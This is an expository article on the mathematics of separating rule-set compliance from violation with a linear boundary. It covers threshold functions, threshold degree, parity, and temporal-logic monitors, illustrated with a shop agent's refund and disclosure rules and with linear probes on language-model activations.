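# Can a Linear Boundary Separate Compliance with a Rule Set from Violation?

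## Rule sets, representations and linear boundaries

A rule set is a list of requirements that must all hold, so a case that breaks even one violates the set. Company policies, data-protection laws and the operating procedures that businesses write for AI agents all have this form. Linear separation, an idea from geometry and statistics, means dividing two groups of points with one flat surface. The question is whether, when behaviour is represented as points, a single flat surface can have every compliant case on one side and every violating case on the other.

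Formally, a rule set is a function that takes a case and returns "compliant" if every rule in the set does, and "violating" otherwise. Rule sets used in practice have from one rule to several dozen. In SOPBench, a test of whether customer-service agents follow written procedures, each task has between 1 and 17 constraints. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) checked agents on another benchmark against 37 policy rules.

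### A customer-service agent with two rules

The running example is an AI agent that answers a shop's customers and acts by calling tools, such as one that looks up an order or one that issues a refund. It has two rules. A refund above $100 (a) needs manager approval (b), and disclosure of account data (c) needs verified identity (d). Each letter stands for a condition, a yes-or-no fact about the case, written as 1 for yes or 0 for no. The refund rule is violated only when a = 1 and b = 0, and the disclosure rule only when c = 1 and d = 0. Three of the four combinations of a rule's own conditions satisfy it, so of the sixteen combinations of all four conditions, 3 × 3 = 9 comply with both rules and the other seven violate at least one.

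Both rules closely resemble rules in use. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a retail policy that requires the agent to confirm the user's ID before doing anything else. In one of the paper's test cases, an agent supervised by DynaGuard, a language model that checks outputs against a policy, looked up an order and disclosed its details to a customer who had not authenticated. The fictional bank in *VAmoS Bench* (2026) defines verification more precisely. The caller must give the last four digits of a card, then a name, and then either the address or the phone number on file. So d is itself the value of a small formula with an "and" and an "or" in it, and what counts as a single condition depends on how far the analyst breaks the rules down.

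Compliance with a conditional rule, "if a then b", depends only on which conditions hold. Compliance with a temporal rule also depends on their order. The temporal version of the disclosure rule requires verification before disclosure. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same requirement as its example of an ordering constraint. If the agent verifies the caller before reading out the account balance in one conversation and afterwards in another, both conversations end with c = 1 and d = 1. Both therefore satisfy the conditional version, but only the first satisfies the temporal version.

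A temporal rule therefore applies to a trace, the ordered sequence of events or messages. Such rules are usually written in linear temporal logic on finite traces, which *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) sets out compactly. Each step of the trace is the set of conditions true at that moment, and formulas add "next" and "until" to the ordinary "and" and "not". "Eventually" and "always" can be defined from these. If d now stands for a successful check, the rule is that either c never happens or c stays false until d happens. The standard way to evaluate such a formula step by step is with a monitor, a finite-state machine that processes the trace and outputs whether the rule holds so far.

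Compound rules join simpler ones with "and", "or" and "not". The retail policy that Kamath and colleagues use also requires a refund to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Xiao and colleagues mix the types in one requirement: an approval must occur, no refund may come before it, and no refund may exceed $42. A $50 refund after approval still violates the requirement. The shop agent's two rules together are also compound, since the agent must satisfy both "if a then b" and "if c then d".

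Whether the rules are fixed in advance also matters. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that kept personal data for four hundred days when a rule required deletion within ninety. The same conduct would comply with a five-hundred-day limit. A boundary for one fixed rule set can have the limit built in, but a boundary that must work for any rule needs the rule to be included in the case it classifies.

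### From cases to points

A representation maps each case to a vector, which is a list of numbers. The simplest representation for the refund rule uses one number for each of the two conditions to show whether it is met, which gives four points in the plane.

| Refund above $100 (a) | Manager approval (b) | Verdict | b − a + 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | compliant | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | compliant | 1.5 |
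| 1 | 1 | compliant | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | violating | −0.5 |

The last column is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. The points where such a sum equals zero form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the flat equivalent in more. The sum is positive for exactly the three compliant cases, so the two classes are linearly separable and the line b − a + 0.5 = 0 is a compliance boundary. Another combination of conditions has such a boundary exactly when it is a threshold function, meaning a true-or-false function that one hyperplane can compute from the conditions themselves.

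The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest points, here 0.35 (the score of 0.5 divided by √2, the length of the weight vector). Doubling every coordinate would double the margin without changing the problem, so it makes sense to divide by the length of the longest vector. That vector is (1, 1), with length 1.41, which gives a relative margin of 0.25, the largest possible for any line. If the representation records approval as 0 or 0.1 instead of 0 or 1, the classes remain separable, but the best relative margin drops to about 0.05.

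This matters for neural networks because their coordinates are partly arbitrary. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that, under standard assumptions, two language models with identical output scores have final-layer representations that differ only by an invertible affine map, some combination of stretching, rotating and shifting. Such a map turns hyperplanes into hyperplanes, so it cannot create or destroy linear separability, though it can change the margin a good deal.

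*Kernel methods in machine learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) opens with a simple method for finding a hyperplane from examples, which averages the points of each class and assigns a new point to the class with the nearer average. For the refund rule, the compliant average is (1/3, 2/3) and the violating one is (1, 0). The difference between them points along b − a, the same direction as before. The boundary is closer to the compliant cases, at b − a = −1/3, and the nearest point is 0.24 away instead of 0.35. This boundary still classifies all four cases correctly.

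Adding coordinates can make a linear boundary possible where the original ones do not allow it. Suppose the shop also requires goodwill credits to be more than $2 and less than $4. Credits of $1 and $5 violate the rule and a credit of $3 complies, so no single cut-off on the amount x separates compliance from violation. The pair (x, x²) does allow a linear boundary, because the weighted sum 6x − x² − 8 is positive exactly when x is between 2 and 4. The map from x to (x, x²) is called a feature map. The boundary is a straight line in the new plane and corresponds to two cut-offs on the original scale, at $2 and $4.

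A kernel computes the inner product of two inputs' feature vectors directly from the inputs, so the features don't have to be written out. The inner product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. For two credits x and y, the feature map above gives xy + (xy)², which can be computed from x and y alone. The class-average method needs only inner products, and so do many better methods. Hofmann and colleagues explain that such methods can therefore use feature spaces with infinitely many coordinates, provided the kernel is easy to evaluate.

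### Activations, probes and AUROC

As a language model processes a text, each layer computes a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). These vectors, called activations, are the model's own representations. Each has 2,048 coordinates in the smallest model that Sadhu and colleagues examine and 8,192 in the largest.

A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations while the model itself stays unchanged, and a linear probe uses one hyperplane. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that takes the inner product of a weight vector with the activation at each token, averages over the tokens, adds a constant and compares the result with a threshold. Sadhu and colleagues instead use the class-average method. They take as few as ten pairs of compliant and violating texts, subtract the average violating activation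 from the average compliant one, and score a new text by projecting its last activation onto the difference. That difference is a candidate verdict direction, a direction in activation space along which compliant and violating cases differ.

The probe is kept simple because a flexible one could learn to work out the verdict by itself, and its success would then be weak evidence of what the activations contained. Lee and Kondor note that a linear probe is hard to confuse with a large network that solves the task on its own.

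Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a violation detector gives two violations scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three compliant cases scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. It ranks five of the six pairs of a violation and a compliant case correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC measures only ranking, but the choice of threshold can also matter a great deal. One of the separate safety classifiers that Sadhu and colleagues tested on regulatory cases had an AUROC of 0.908, yet at its default threshold it scored only 0.158 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed violations and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Resetting the threshold with ten labelled pairs raised its F1 to 0.804.

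### Three questions in one

The question in the title has three parts, and much of the disagreement about it comes from people answering different ones.

1. Does a linear representation exist? This asks for some map from cases to vectors, and some hyperplane, that together reproduce the rule set's verdict on every case. It is a mathematical question and the answer can be "yes" for a disappointing reason. A map whose only coordinate is the verdict itself qualifies, but then all the work has gone into computing the map.
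2. Is the representation small, with a usable margin? The number of coordinates determines what the representation costs to store and, roughly, how many examples it takes to fit a boundary. The margin determines how much disturbance the boundary can stand.
3. Does a trained model hold it? Nothing in ordinary training obliges a network to arrange its activations around a shop's refund policy, so only experiments can settle this. They are easy to misread, because a probe may separate the test cases by topic or wording and have nothing to do with the rule.

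A "yes" to the third question for a given rule set implies a "yes" to the first, and the reverse does not hold.

In practice, the vectors are disturbed even when the model and input stay the same, because activations vary slightly with the server's batch size and numerical precision. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained 768 probes to test whether this noise breaks them, and found it harmless for probes on the prompt. Changes in the input are a harder test. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts generalise badly to long ones.

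### Why people want a linear boundary

The main attraction is cost. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost nothing. In the work by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the best probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as prompted language models did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the company has put probes of this kind into use in Gemini. (The selected design weighted tokens by attention and was more elaborate than a single hyperplane.)

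Low compute use alone isn't a decisive argument for a probe, since conventional software can also run quickly. The checker that Xiao and colleagues built from temporal formulas took 0.16 milliseconds per tool call on one benchmark, with no model involved. On another benchmark, though, the violations it missed depended on meaning that tool names and arguments did not reveal. A probe would be useful for such violations. For example, the text of a reply may clearly disclose account data even when the tool calls give no sign of it.

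Probes also need labelled examples, and a probe for compliance may need many of them. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, compared probes for several properties of conversations. On the largest model, probes for high-stakes situations improved little after 110 to 170 synthetic examples. Probes for whether a reply followed the user's instruction, the property closest to compliance with a rule, needed 350 or more, mostly because examples of one kind of failure did little to help the probes detect other kinds.

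A linear boundary is also relatively easy to inspect. In the refund example, the weights are −1 for a large refund and +1 for approval, and anyone can see the rule in them. Weights on 2,048 activation coordinates are much harder to read, but we can still compare the direction they define with others, such as one for negative sentiment, to check whether the two are essentially the same.

Engineers can also control a model's behavior by adding a direction to its activations during generation, or subtracting it. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a second use for the vectors that detect a concept. A verdict direction would indicate which way to shift the activations, but shifting them along a direction that detects violations doesn't necessarily prevent violations.

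Five views of the matter recur in the literature:

- Some representation always makes the boundary linear, a position that draws on kernel theory.
- No compact representation can serve a large variety of rule sets at once, whatever may be true of any one of them.
- Trained language models already hold the verdict as a direction, as one would expect from the linear representation hypothesis, which Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, summarise as the proposal that networks encode high-level concepts as linear directions.
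- The compliant region needs several flat faces, as in the "safety polytope" of Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, or else a curved boundary such as the cones that Uehara and colleagues try.
- Only single conditions are linear, and the logic that combines them belongs outside the model, which is how Rozenfeld and colleagues build their detector.

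## Which combinations of conditions one hyperplane can separate

The refund rule, "if a then b", is linear because it holds exactly when b − a is above −1/2, and the disclosure rule is linear in the same way. The shop agent has to follow both rules. Four of the 16 cases are enough to prove that no hyperplane on a, b, c and d separates the nine that comply with both rules from the seven that don't.

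| Case | (a, b, c, d) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Large refund with approval; no disclosure, no identity check | (1, 1, 0, 0) | compliant |
| Disclosure to a verified customer; no large refund, no approval | (0, 0, 1, 1) | compliant |
| Large refund without approval; customer verified, no disclosure | (1, 0, 0, 1) | violating |
| Disclosure to an unverified customer; approval on file, no large refund | (0, 1, 1, 0) | violating |

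The two compliant vectors sum to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do the two violating ones, so both pairs have the same midpoint, (½, ½, ½, ½). Any linear score at a midpoint is the average of its values at the two ends. A score that was positive on both compliant vectors and negative on both violating ones would therefore have to be both positive and negative at this midpoint, so no hyperplane can separate the two pairs.

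The underlying problem is that a weighted sum lets conditions compensate for each other. In the last case, the refund has an approval it didn't need. Approval must have a positive weight because it can make a violating refund compliant, so the unneeded approval still raises the score and helps offset the missing identity check.

The proof assumes that needless approvals and needless identity checks both occur. Suppose the shop's software creates an approval record only for refunds above $100. Then four of the sixteen cases can't happen, and the condition 2(b − a) + (d − c) > −1/2 correctly sorts the other twelve. So whether a linear boundary exists depends on which combinations can occur as well as on the rules. Needless identity checks are probably common, because the retail policy that Kamath and colleagues quote requires the agent to confirm every customer's ID at the start.

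### The same test on other rules

The midpoint test also rules out exclusive-or, the requirement that exactly one of two conditions hold. Suppose a refund must go to the original payment method or to a gift card, and never to both. The compliant cases (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same midpoint as the violating cases (0, 0) and (1, 1). (Whether language models form an exclusive-or of two features internally is a matter for experiment.)

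One hyperplane also cannot separate compliance from violation for the rule "if a then b, otherwise r". Here every case is a refund, and r means that the customer has a receipt, which the shop requires for refunds of $100 or less. Written as (a, b, r), the compliant cases (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) add up to (1, 1, 1), and so do the violating cases (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0).

A single hyperplane cannot separate compliance from violation even for a chain of two rules. Suppose a large refund needs approval, and approval needs a verified identity. Doing nothing and doing all three both comply, while approving without verification and refunding a verified customer without approval are both violations. In the order (refund, approval, verification), the compliant cases are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the violations are (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Both pairs again have the same sum, (1, 1, 1).

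If two compliant cases have the same sum as two violating cases, no hyperplane can separate compliance from violation, but the absence of such a match doesn't prove that a separating hyperplane exists. *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points* (2017) gives the exact criterion: a function is a threshold function, meaning one hyperplane can separate its two classes, if and only if no collection of compliant cases has the same sum as an equally large collection of violating cases, with repeats allowed.

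One hyperplane can separate compliance from violation for many useful rules. The rule "if a then both b and d" can be written as b + d − 2a > −1/2, and "if a or c, then b" as 2b − a − c > −1/2. "At least two of three managers must approve" only requires the approvals to add up to 2 or more. *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (Anthony, 2026) discusses a broader family called nested functions. A nested function starts with a single condition and adds others one at a time with "and" or "or", using each condition once, negated if necessary. Every nested function is a threshold function, so one hyperplane is enough to separate the cases that satisfy it from those that don't.

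For example, the bank's disclosure rule in VAmoS Bench has five basic conditions once we break down "verified" into card digits, a name, and either an address or a phone number. It is still linear if we ignore the order of the steps. We can give 2 points each for the digits and the name, 1 point each for the address and the phone number, and subtract 5 if the agent discloses account data. The total is zero or more exactly when the agent complies.

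### Counting violations

The two-rule set becomes linear once we add two coordinates, the products ab and cd. The expression a(1 − b) equals 1 when the agent breaks the refund rule and 0 otherwise, and c(1 − d) does the same for the disclosure rule. Their sum is the number of violations:

a(1 − b) + c(1 − d) = a − ab + c − cd

This is a weighted sum of the six coordinates a, b, c, d, ab and cd, and a case complies exactly when the sum is below 1/2. The midpoints no longer coincide either, because the compliant pair now adds up to (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the violating pair to (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0).

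Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert used this device while studying perceptrons, early learning machines that compare a weighted sum with a threshold. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967), they test whether a figure is convex by counting the pairs of points in the figure whose midpoint falls outside it. The figure is convex exactly when the count is below 1.

For n rules of any kind, let vᵢ be 1 if a case breaks rule i and 0 if it doesn't. With these violation indicators as coordinates, every compliant case is at the origin, and the hyperplane v₁ + … + vₙ = 1/2 separates compliant cases from those that break at least one rule. The weight vector (1, …, 1) has length √n, so a case with k violations is |k − 1/2|/√n from the hyperplane. The nearest cases have zero or one violation and are 1/(2√n) away.

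If each rule can be broken on its own, no other hyperplane on these coordinates has a larger margin. The average of the n single-violation cases, (1/n, …, 1/n), is 1/√n from the origin. A hyperplane that separates the two points can therefore be at most 1/(2√n) from both.

The distance is 0.35 for the shop's two rules and would be 0.08 for the 37 rules in the benchmark that Xiao and colleagues used. The relative margin, which is this distance divided by the length of the longest vector, shrinks faster. If a single case can break all n rules, the longest vector has length √n and the relative margin is 1/(2n), or about 0.014 for 37 rules.

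Small errors in the indicators are much more dangerous when they share a bias than when they are independent and centred on zero. Suppose 37 imperfect detectors supply the indicators, and each gives 0.02 instead of 0 on a compliant case. The total is 0.74, which puts the case on the violating side even though every detector was nearly right. If the errors had the same typical size but were independent and centred on zero, they would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be off by about 0.12.

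Each indicator is the result of checking one rule. This representation makes it easy to combine the results with "and", but each rule still has to be checked first.

### How rare threshold functions are

With n conditions, there are 2ⁿ possible cases and 2 to the power 2ⁿ ways to label them compliant or violating. The share of these labelings that a single hyperplane can reproduce falls quickly as n grows.

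| Conditions | Possible functions | Threshold functions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 41% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.002% |

A hyperplane can represent every function of two conditions except exclusive-or and its opposite, "both or neither". Functions that a hyperplane can represent are called threshold functions, and Anthony uses the bound that there are at most 2 to the power n² of them for n conditions. With ten conditions, that is at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions.

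These shares don't give the probability that a real policy is linearly separable, because people don't choose verdicts at random when they write rules. Many of the rules they do write are nested functions, which are all linearly separable. The midpoint proof is a more serious problem for a linear boundary than the table is, because it concerns two very ordinary rules.

Because threshold functions are rare, a few examples can be enough to identify one. For the refund rule, three are enough. If we know that the rule is linear, that (0, 0) and (1, 1) comply, and that (1, 0) violates, then (0, 1) must comply. If it violated, the point halfway between the two compliant cases would also be halfway between the two violations, so it would have to lie on both sides of the boundary. Anthony shows that n + 1 well-chosen examples are always enough for a nested function that depends on all n conditions,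 and that the average number needed across all threshold functions is at most 2n. Randomly collected examples would be less efficient.

### Threshold degree

When a hyperplane on the conditions alone cannot separate compliance from violation, a hyperplane on products of conditions may be able to. The threshold degree of a rule set is the smallest d for which a hyperplane works on products of at most d conditions. Sherstov and Wu (2019), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC^0*, define it equivalently as the least degree of a polynomial whose sign distinguishes compliance from violation. Minsky and Papert called it "order". A polynomial probe uses the same method with a language model's activations in place of conditions.

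Counting violations shows that a rule set has degree at most k if no rule involves more than k conditions. Each rule's violation indicator is a polynomial of degree at most k, and adding the indicators doesn't raise the degree. A set of a thousand two-condition rules therefore has degree at most 2. Convexity has degree at most 3 however fine the grid, because each check involves three points.

| Requirement | Threshold degree |
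|---|---|
| If a then b | 1 |
| At least k of n conditions | 1 |
| Exactly k of n conditions (0 < k < n) | 2 |
| If a then b, otherwise r | 2 |
| Two or more separate rules of the form "if a then b" | 2 |
| An odd number of n conditions | n |

A function of degree d on n conditions is linear in a space with one coordinate for each product of at most d conditions, including a constant. Thirty-seven rules with two separate conditions each involve 74 conditions, and degree 2 gives 2,776 coordinates. Someone who knows the rules can write down just the 37 pairwise products that matter, but a learner that isn't given the rules has to consider all 2,701.

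Separating an arbitrary function of many conditions with one hyperplane takes an impractical number of coordinates. Anthony (2026), in *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree*, proved a 1991 conjecture that almost every function of n conditions has threshold degree n/2 when n is even. (When n is odd, the threshold degree is one of the two whole numbers on either side of n/2.) For a typical function of 74 conditions, the hyperplane would need products of up to 37 conditions as coordinates, about 10²² in all.

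### Parity

The worst case is parity, the requirement that an odd number of conditions hold. Minsky and Papert proved that its threshold degree is n, the maximum. Parity depends only on how many conditions hold, so a polynomial that gives the right verdicts still gives them after we average it over all reorderings of the conditions. The averaged score is a polynomial in t, the number of conditions that hold, and its degree is no higher than the original's. It has to change sign at each of the n steps from t = 0 to t = n, which a polynomial of degree below n can't do.

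Besides high degree, a polynomial for parity over n 0/1 conditions needs all 2ⁿ products of those conditions. *Polynomials that Sign Represent Parity and Descartes' Rule of Signs* gives another proof of this result. The weights also grow, and *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023), a guide to Minsky and Papert's 1969 book, works through the proof. If the score is at least 1 on odd cases and at most 0 on even ones, then after the averaging step the weight on each product of M + 1 conditions has magnitude at least 2ᴹ. A linear boundary over these products exists, but Minsky and Papert remarked that storing its weights would take more memory than storing the full list of patterns.

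Few policies require an odd number of anything, but compliance can depend on parity in the recorded data because of how a log is kept. Suppose a shop may send marketing only to customers who have consented, and its log records each time a customer flipped the consent switch but not the switch's current setting. If the switch started off, it is on exactly when the number of flips is odd. Storing the current setting as a coordinate removes the need to compute parity.

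Coding conditions as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1 also helps, because parity is then a single product of all n conditions (*Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width*, 2025). The product still has degree n, but the hyperplane needs one coordinate instead of 2ⁿ.

### Rules with many ways to comply

Minsky and Papert's "one-in-a-box" function is closer to a real rule set. It has m boxes of conditions and is true when at least one condition in every box holds. We can treat each box as a rule and its contents as the permitted ways of satisfying it, such as the documents a bank accepts as proof of identity. Each rule alone is linear, since it holds when the number of true conditions in its box is at least 1. Minsky and Papert proved that if each box has 4m² conditions, the whole set has threshold degree m.

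Liu gives a short form of the proof, which starts with the same averaging step, applied within each box. Averaging turns a polynomial of degree k into one of degree at most k in the counts t₁, …, tₘ, where tᵢ is the number of conditions that hold in box i. Now set tᵢ = (t − (2i − 1))² and let t run from 0 to 2m. At each odd t below 2m, exactly one count is zero, so the case breaks a rule. At each even t, no count is zero, so the case complies. The verdict changes 2m times, and the polynomial in t has degree at most 2k, so k must be at least m. The boxes have to be large because the counts go up to (2m − 1)².

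Degree m is also enough, because the product of the m box totals is positive exactly when no box is empty. For ten rules with 400 options each, that product expands into about 10²⁶ terms, each a product of ten conditions. A polynomial that counts violations has degree s, where s is the number of options per rule. The threshold degree for m rules with s options each is therefore at most the smaller of m and s. The rule "if a then b" has s = 2, since the agent can comply by either refraining from the large refund or getting approval.

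The degree is therefore high only when there are both many rules and many options per rule, and even then it grows slowly. For N conditions in total, Minsky and Papert's lower bound is the cube root of N/4, which is still below 3 at N = 100. Sherstov and Wu report a nearly matching upper bound, due to Klivans and Servedio, for any moderately long list of "or" clauses that must all hold. Deeper nesting can raise the degree further. Sherstov and Wu construct functions that alternate "and" and "or" over more levels, and the degree of these functions gets close to N as the number of levels increases.

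Two rules that compare totals can each be linear even when no single hyperplane separates compliance with both from violation. Suppose the legal team's sign-offs must outnumber the open objections, and the finance team's sign-offs must too. Minsky and Papert showed that the polynomial degree needed to separate compliance with both rules from violation grows without limit as the groups get larger. Their published argument left a gap concerning "or", which Bruce and Easdown (1992) closed in *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons* with a simpler pair of rules, each requiring at least half of a separate group. Sherstov (2009), in *The Intersection of Two Halfspaces Has High Threshold Degree*, showed that two majority votes need a degree proportional to log n, while two weighted votes whose weights double from one block of conditions to the next can need a degree proportional to √n.

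### Exceptions to exceptions

A rule with exceptions can still have a linear boundary. For example, a shop might forbid refunds after thirty days unless the goods are faulty, with no exception if the customer caused the fault. A linear score can give 2 points for a late refund, subtract 1 if the goods are faulty and add 1 if the customer caused the fault. The refund violates the rule exactly when the total is above 1.5.

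The general form is a decision list, in which the first matching item on a ranked list determines the verdict. One hyperplane can represent any decision list on single conditions, because we can give each item more weight than all the lower-ranked items together. Doubling the weight at each step up the list is enough, but it shrinks the margin. With twenty ranks of alternating verdicts, these weights put the nearest case less than a millionth of a unit from the boundary.

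Better weights improve on that figure but can't avoid exponential growth. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* cites a long-known result that, for a list whose verdicts alternate from rank to rank, a single hyperplane with whole-number weights needs a total weight exponential in n. Podolskii and Proskurin (2022) showed in *Polynomial Threshold Functions for Decision Lists* that adding products of up to d conditions reduces the total weight to about 2 to the power n/d², up to a constant in the exponent, which is the best possible for moderate d. They also found that the weights can be far smaller if only a few conditions can hold in any one case, as is likely with a long list of unusual exceptions. If at most k conditions can hold at once, products of up to about √k conditions are enough to keep the total weight polynomial in n for any fixed k.

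## What a representation of the history must hold for temporal rules

The temporal version of the disclosure rule requires the agent to verify the customer before the first disclosure, but the coordinates so far ignore the order of events. Let V be a successful identity check and D a disclosure of account data. The trace VD complies with the rule and DV violates it. Each contains one V and one D, so a representation that only counts events puts both at the point (1, 1), and no boundary can separate them. Adding products of coordinates, which helped with conditional rules, can't help here because any function of the counts has the same value for both traces. The representation therefore has to keep some information about order.

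### From a formula to a monitor

In linear temporal logic on finite traces, a formula is true or false at each position of a trace, and the trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at the first position. "Next φ" is true if there is a next position and φ is true there. "φ until ψ" is true if ψ is true now or later and φ is true at every position from now until just before then. The disclosure rule is "D never happens, or 'not D' until V".

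"φ until ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ until ψ" is true at the next position. A program can therefore process a trace by replacing the formula, after each event, with whatever the rest of the trace must satisfy. For the disclosure rule, V leaves nothing to satisfy, D makes the formula permanently false, and any other event leaves it unchanged. The resulting monitor has three states, "waiting", "verified" and "broken". It starts in "waiting", and a trace complies unless the monitor ends in "broken".

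Three is also the minimum. A disclosure breaks the rule after an empty history but not after V, and after D the rule is already broken. The Myhill–Nerode theorem generalizes this. If a system computes each new vector from only the previous vector and the latest event, it must give two histories different vectors whenever some continuation, added to both, would produce different verdicts. It therefore needs at least as many vectors as the smallest monitor has states. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, can avoid this requirement because it can use all the earlier events at every step.

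Small differences in a rule's wording can greatly change the number of states a monitor needs. If a disclosure requires a check somewhere in the previous 20 events, the monitor only has to track how long ago the last check was, and 22 states are enough. If the check must come exactly 20 events earlier, the monitor has to record which of the last 20 events were checks, which takes more than a million states. In the worst case, the number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

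### Several rules at once

The usual way to turn a monitor's state into a vector is one-hot coding. The vector has one coordinate per state, equal to 1 for the current state and 0 for the others. With this coding, the disclosure rule is linear, because a trace complies exactly when the "broken" coordinate is below 1/2.

For a set of rules, we can run one monitor per rule and join their one-hot vectors end to end. The "broken" coordinates are the violation indicators from the previous section, so a linear boundary separates compliance with the whole set from violation. The sum of these coordinates is below 1/2 exactly when the trace complies. Some monitors have more than one rejecting state. For example, if a log entry must follow every disclosure, a trace that ends with an entry missing violates the rule, even though one more event would have repaired it. For such a rule, the indicator is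 the sum of the coordinates of all its rejecting states.

Joining the vectors adds the numbers of states, whereas a single monitor for the whole set can multiply them. For 37 rules with three states each, the joined vector has 111 coordinates, but a single monitor could need 3³⁷ states, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁷. The joined vector also has a larger relative margin, about 0.017 with suitable weights, regardless of trace length. One-hot coding of the single monitor gives a relative margin of about one millionth if all combinations of states can occur.

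The one advantage of the larger representation is that any function of the monitors' states is linear in it. For example, "exactly one of these two temporal rules must hold" is an exclusive-or, so it is linear in the combined states but not in the joined vector. A rule set in which every rule must hold doesn't need the larger representation.

### Rules that depend only on subsequences

Instead of running a monitor for each rule, we could record which subsequences a trace contains. A subsequence keeps the order of events but can skip some of them. If the verdict depends only on which subsequences up to some fixed length are present, the compliant traces form what van Rooijen and Zeitoun (2013), in *The Separation Problem for Regular Languages by Piecewise Testable Languages*, and others call a piecewise-testable language. ("Language" here just means a set of traces.)

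Rules of the form "never X after Y" are piecewise-testable. For example, a rule might forbid an agent from sending a marketing message (M) after a customer withdraws consent (W). A trace violates this rule exactly when it contains the subsequence WM. If the representation has a coordinate for each possible subsequence, set to 1 when the trace contains it and 0 otherwise, the rule is linear and needs a weight only on the coordinate for WM.

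Leonid Kontorovich, Corinna Cortes and Mehryar Mohri proved in 2006 that every piecewise-testable rule is linear if the representation includes subsequences of every length. This holds even when the verdict is an exclusive-or of two subsequences. The result also follows from a theorem by Czerwiński, Martens and Masopust in *Efficient Separability of Regular Languages by Subsequences and Suffixes* (2018). They show that a set of traces is piecewise-testable exactly when a finite ranked list of subsequences can decide membership, with the first subsequence that the trace contains determining the verdict. This is a decision list, so one hyperplane is enough.

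Take the rule that exactly one of V and D must occur. With coordinates for V and D alone it is an exclusive-or, which isn't linear. With coordinates for VD and DV as well, a trace complies exactly when

x(V) + x(D) − 2x(VD) − 2x(DV) > 1/2,

where x(·) is 1 if the trace contains the subsequence. If both events occur, at least one of the two pairs must be present, and that cancels the points for V and D.

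The corresponding kernel counts the distinct subsequences that two traces share. VD contains four (the empty one, V, D and VD) and shares three of them with DV. This kernel is a rational kernel, a similarity measure that a weighted finite-state machine can compute without listing the features. *Rational Kernels* (Ghose, 2019) surveys the family and its use in deciding whether a sequence belongs to a formal language. Some of these kernels give less weight to events that are far apart, which can be a mistake when checking compliance. If every skipped event multiplies the weight of a pair by 0.9, a withdrawal and a message with 50 events between them contribute only 0.005, although the message is as much a violation as an immediate one would be.

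Including subsequences of every length greatly reduces the relative margin. A trace that alternates between W and M for 40 events has about 433 million distinct subsequences, so its vector has a length of about 20,800. The boundary for "no M after W" is 0.5 from the nearest case, which gives a relative margin of about 0.00002. No other boundary in this space can have a much larger margin, because the traces WM and MW are only √2 apart. If we know that pairs are enough and leave out longer subsequences, the 40-event trace has only seven features and the relative margin is 0.19.

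### When events repeat

If each event can happen only once, "verify before the first disclosure" is piecewise-testable too. A trace violates it when it contains D but not VD, that is, when x(D) − x(VD) > 1/2.

This stops working when both events can repeat. The trace (VD)ⁿ, which is VD repeated n times, starts with a check and complies with the rule, while (DV)ⁿ starts with a disclosure and violates it. But every sequence of n or fewer Vs and Ds is a subsequence of both traces, because each repetition can supply the next event. For n = 2, both VDVD and DVDV contain VV, VD, DV and DD. For any maximum length, two traces have the same features but opposite verdicts, so the rule isn't piecewise-testable.

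We can also see this by adding events at the front of a trace. In the series VD, DVD, VDVD, DVDVD and so on, each trace is a subsequence of the next and the verdict changes every time. Czerwiński and colleagues generalise a result by Jacques Stern and show that a rule is piecewise-testable exactly when no infinite series of this kind exists.

As with conditional rules, the answer depends on which cases can occur. If the shop's software ends the conversation after one disclosure, D can't repeat and subsequences are enough. An analyst can check automatically whether subsequences are enough. Given one finite-state machine for the compliant traces that can occur and another for the violating ones, algorithms by van Rooijen and Zeitoun and by Czerwiński and colleagues decide in polynomial time whether a piecewise-testable language separates the two sets of traces.

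Even with repeated events, the rule is linear in the three states of its monitor. It is also linear in a single feature that records whether D is the first event left after we delete everything except V and D. Hayashi and Kamigaito (2025), in *From Formal Language Theory to Statistical Learning*, study features like this one for six standard "subregular" classes, which are simpler than the full range of rules that finite-state monitors can check. The features include adjacent events, subsequences, capped counts, and adjacent events after deletion of the irrelevant ones.

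| Rule | Linear in event counts? | Linear in subsequences? | Linear in adjacent pairs after deletion? | Monitor states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
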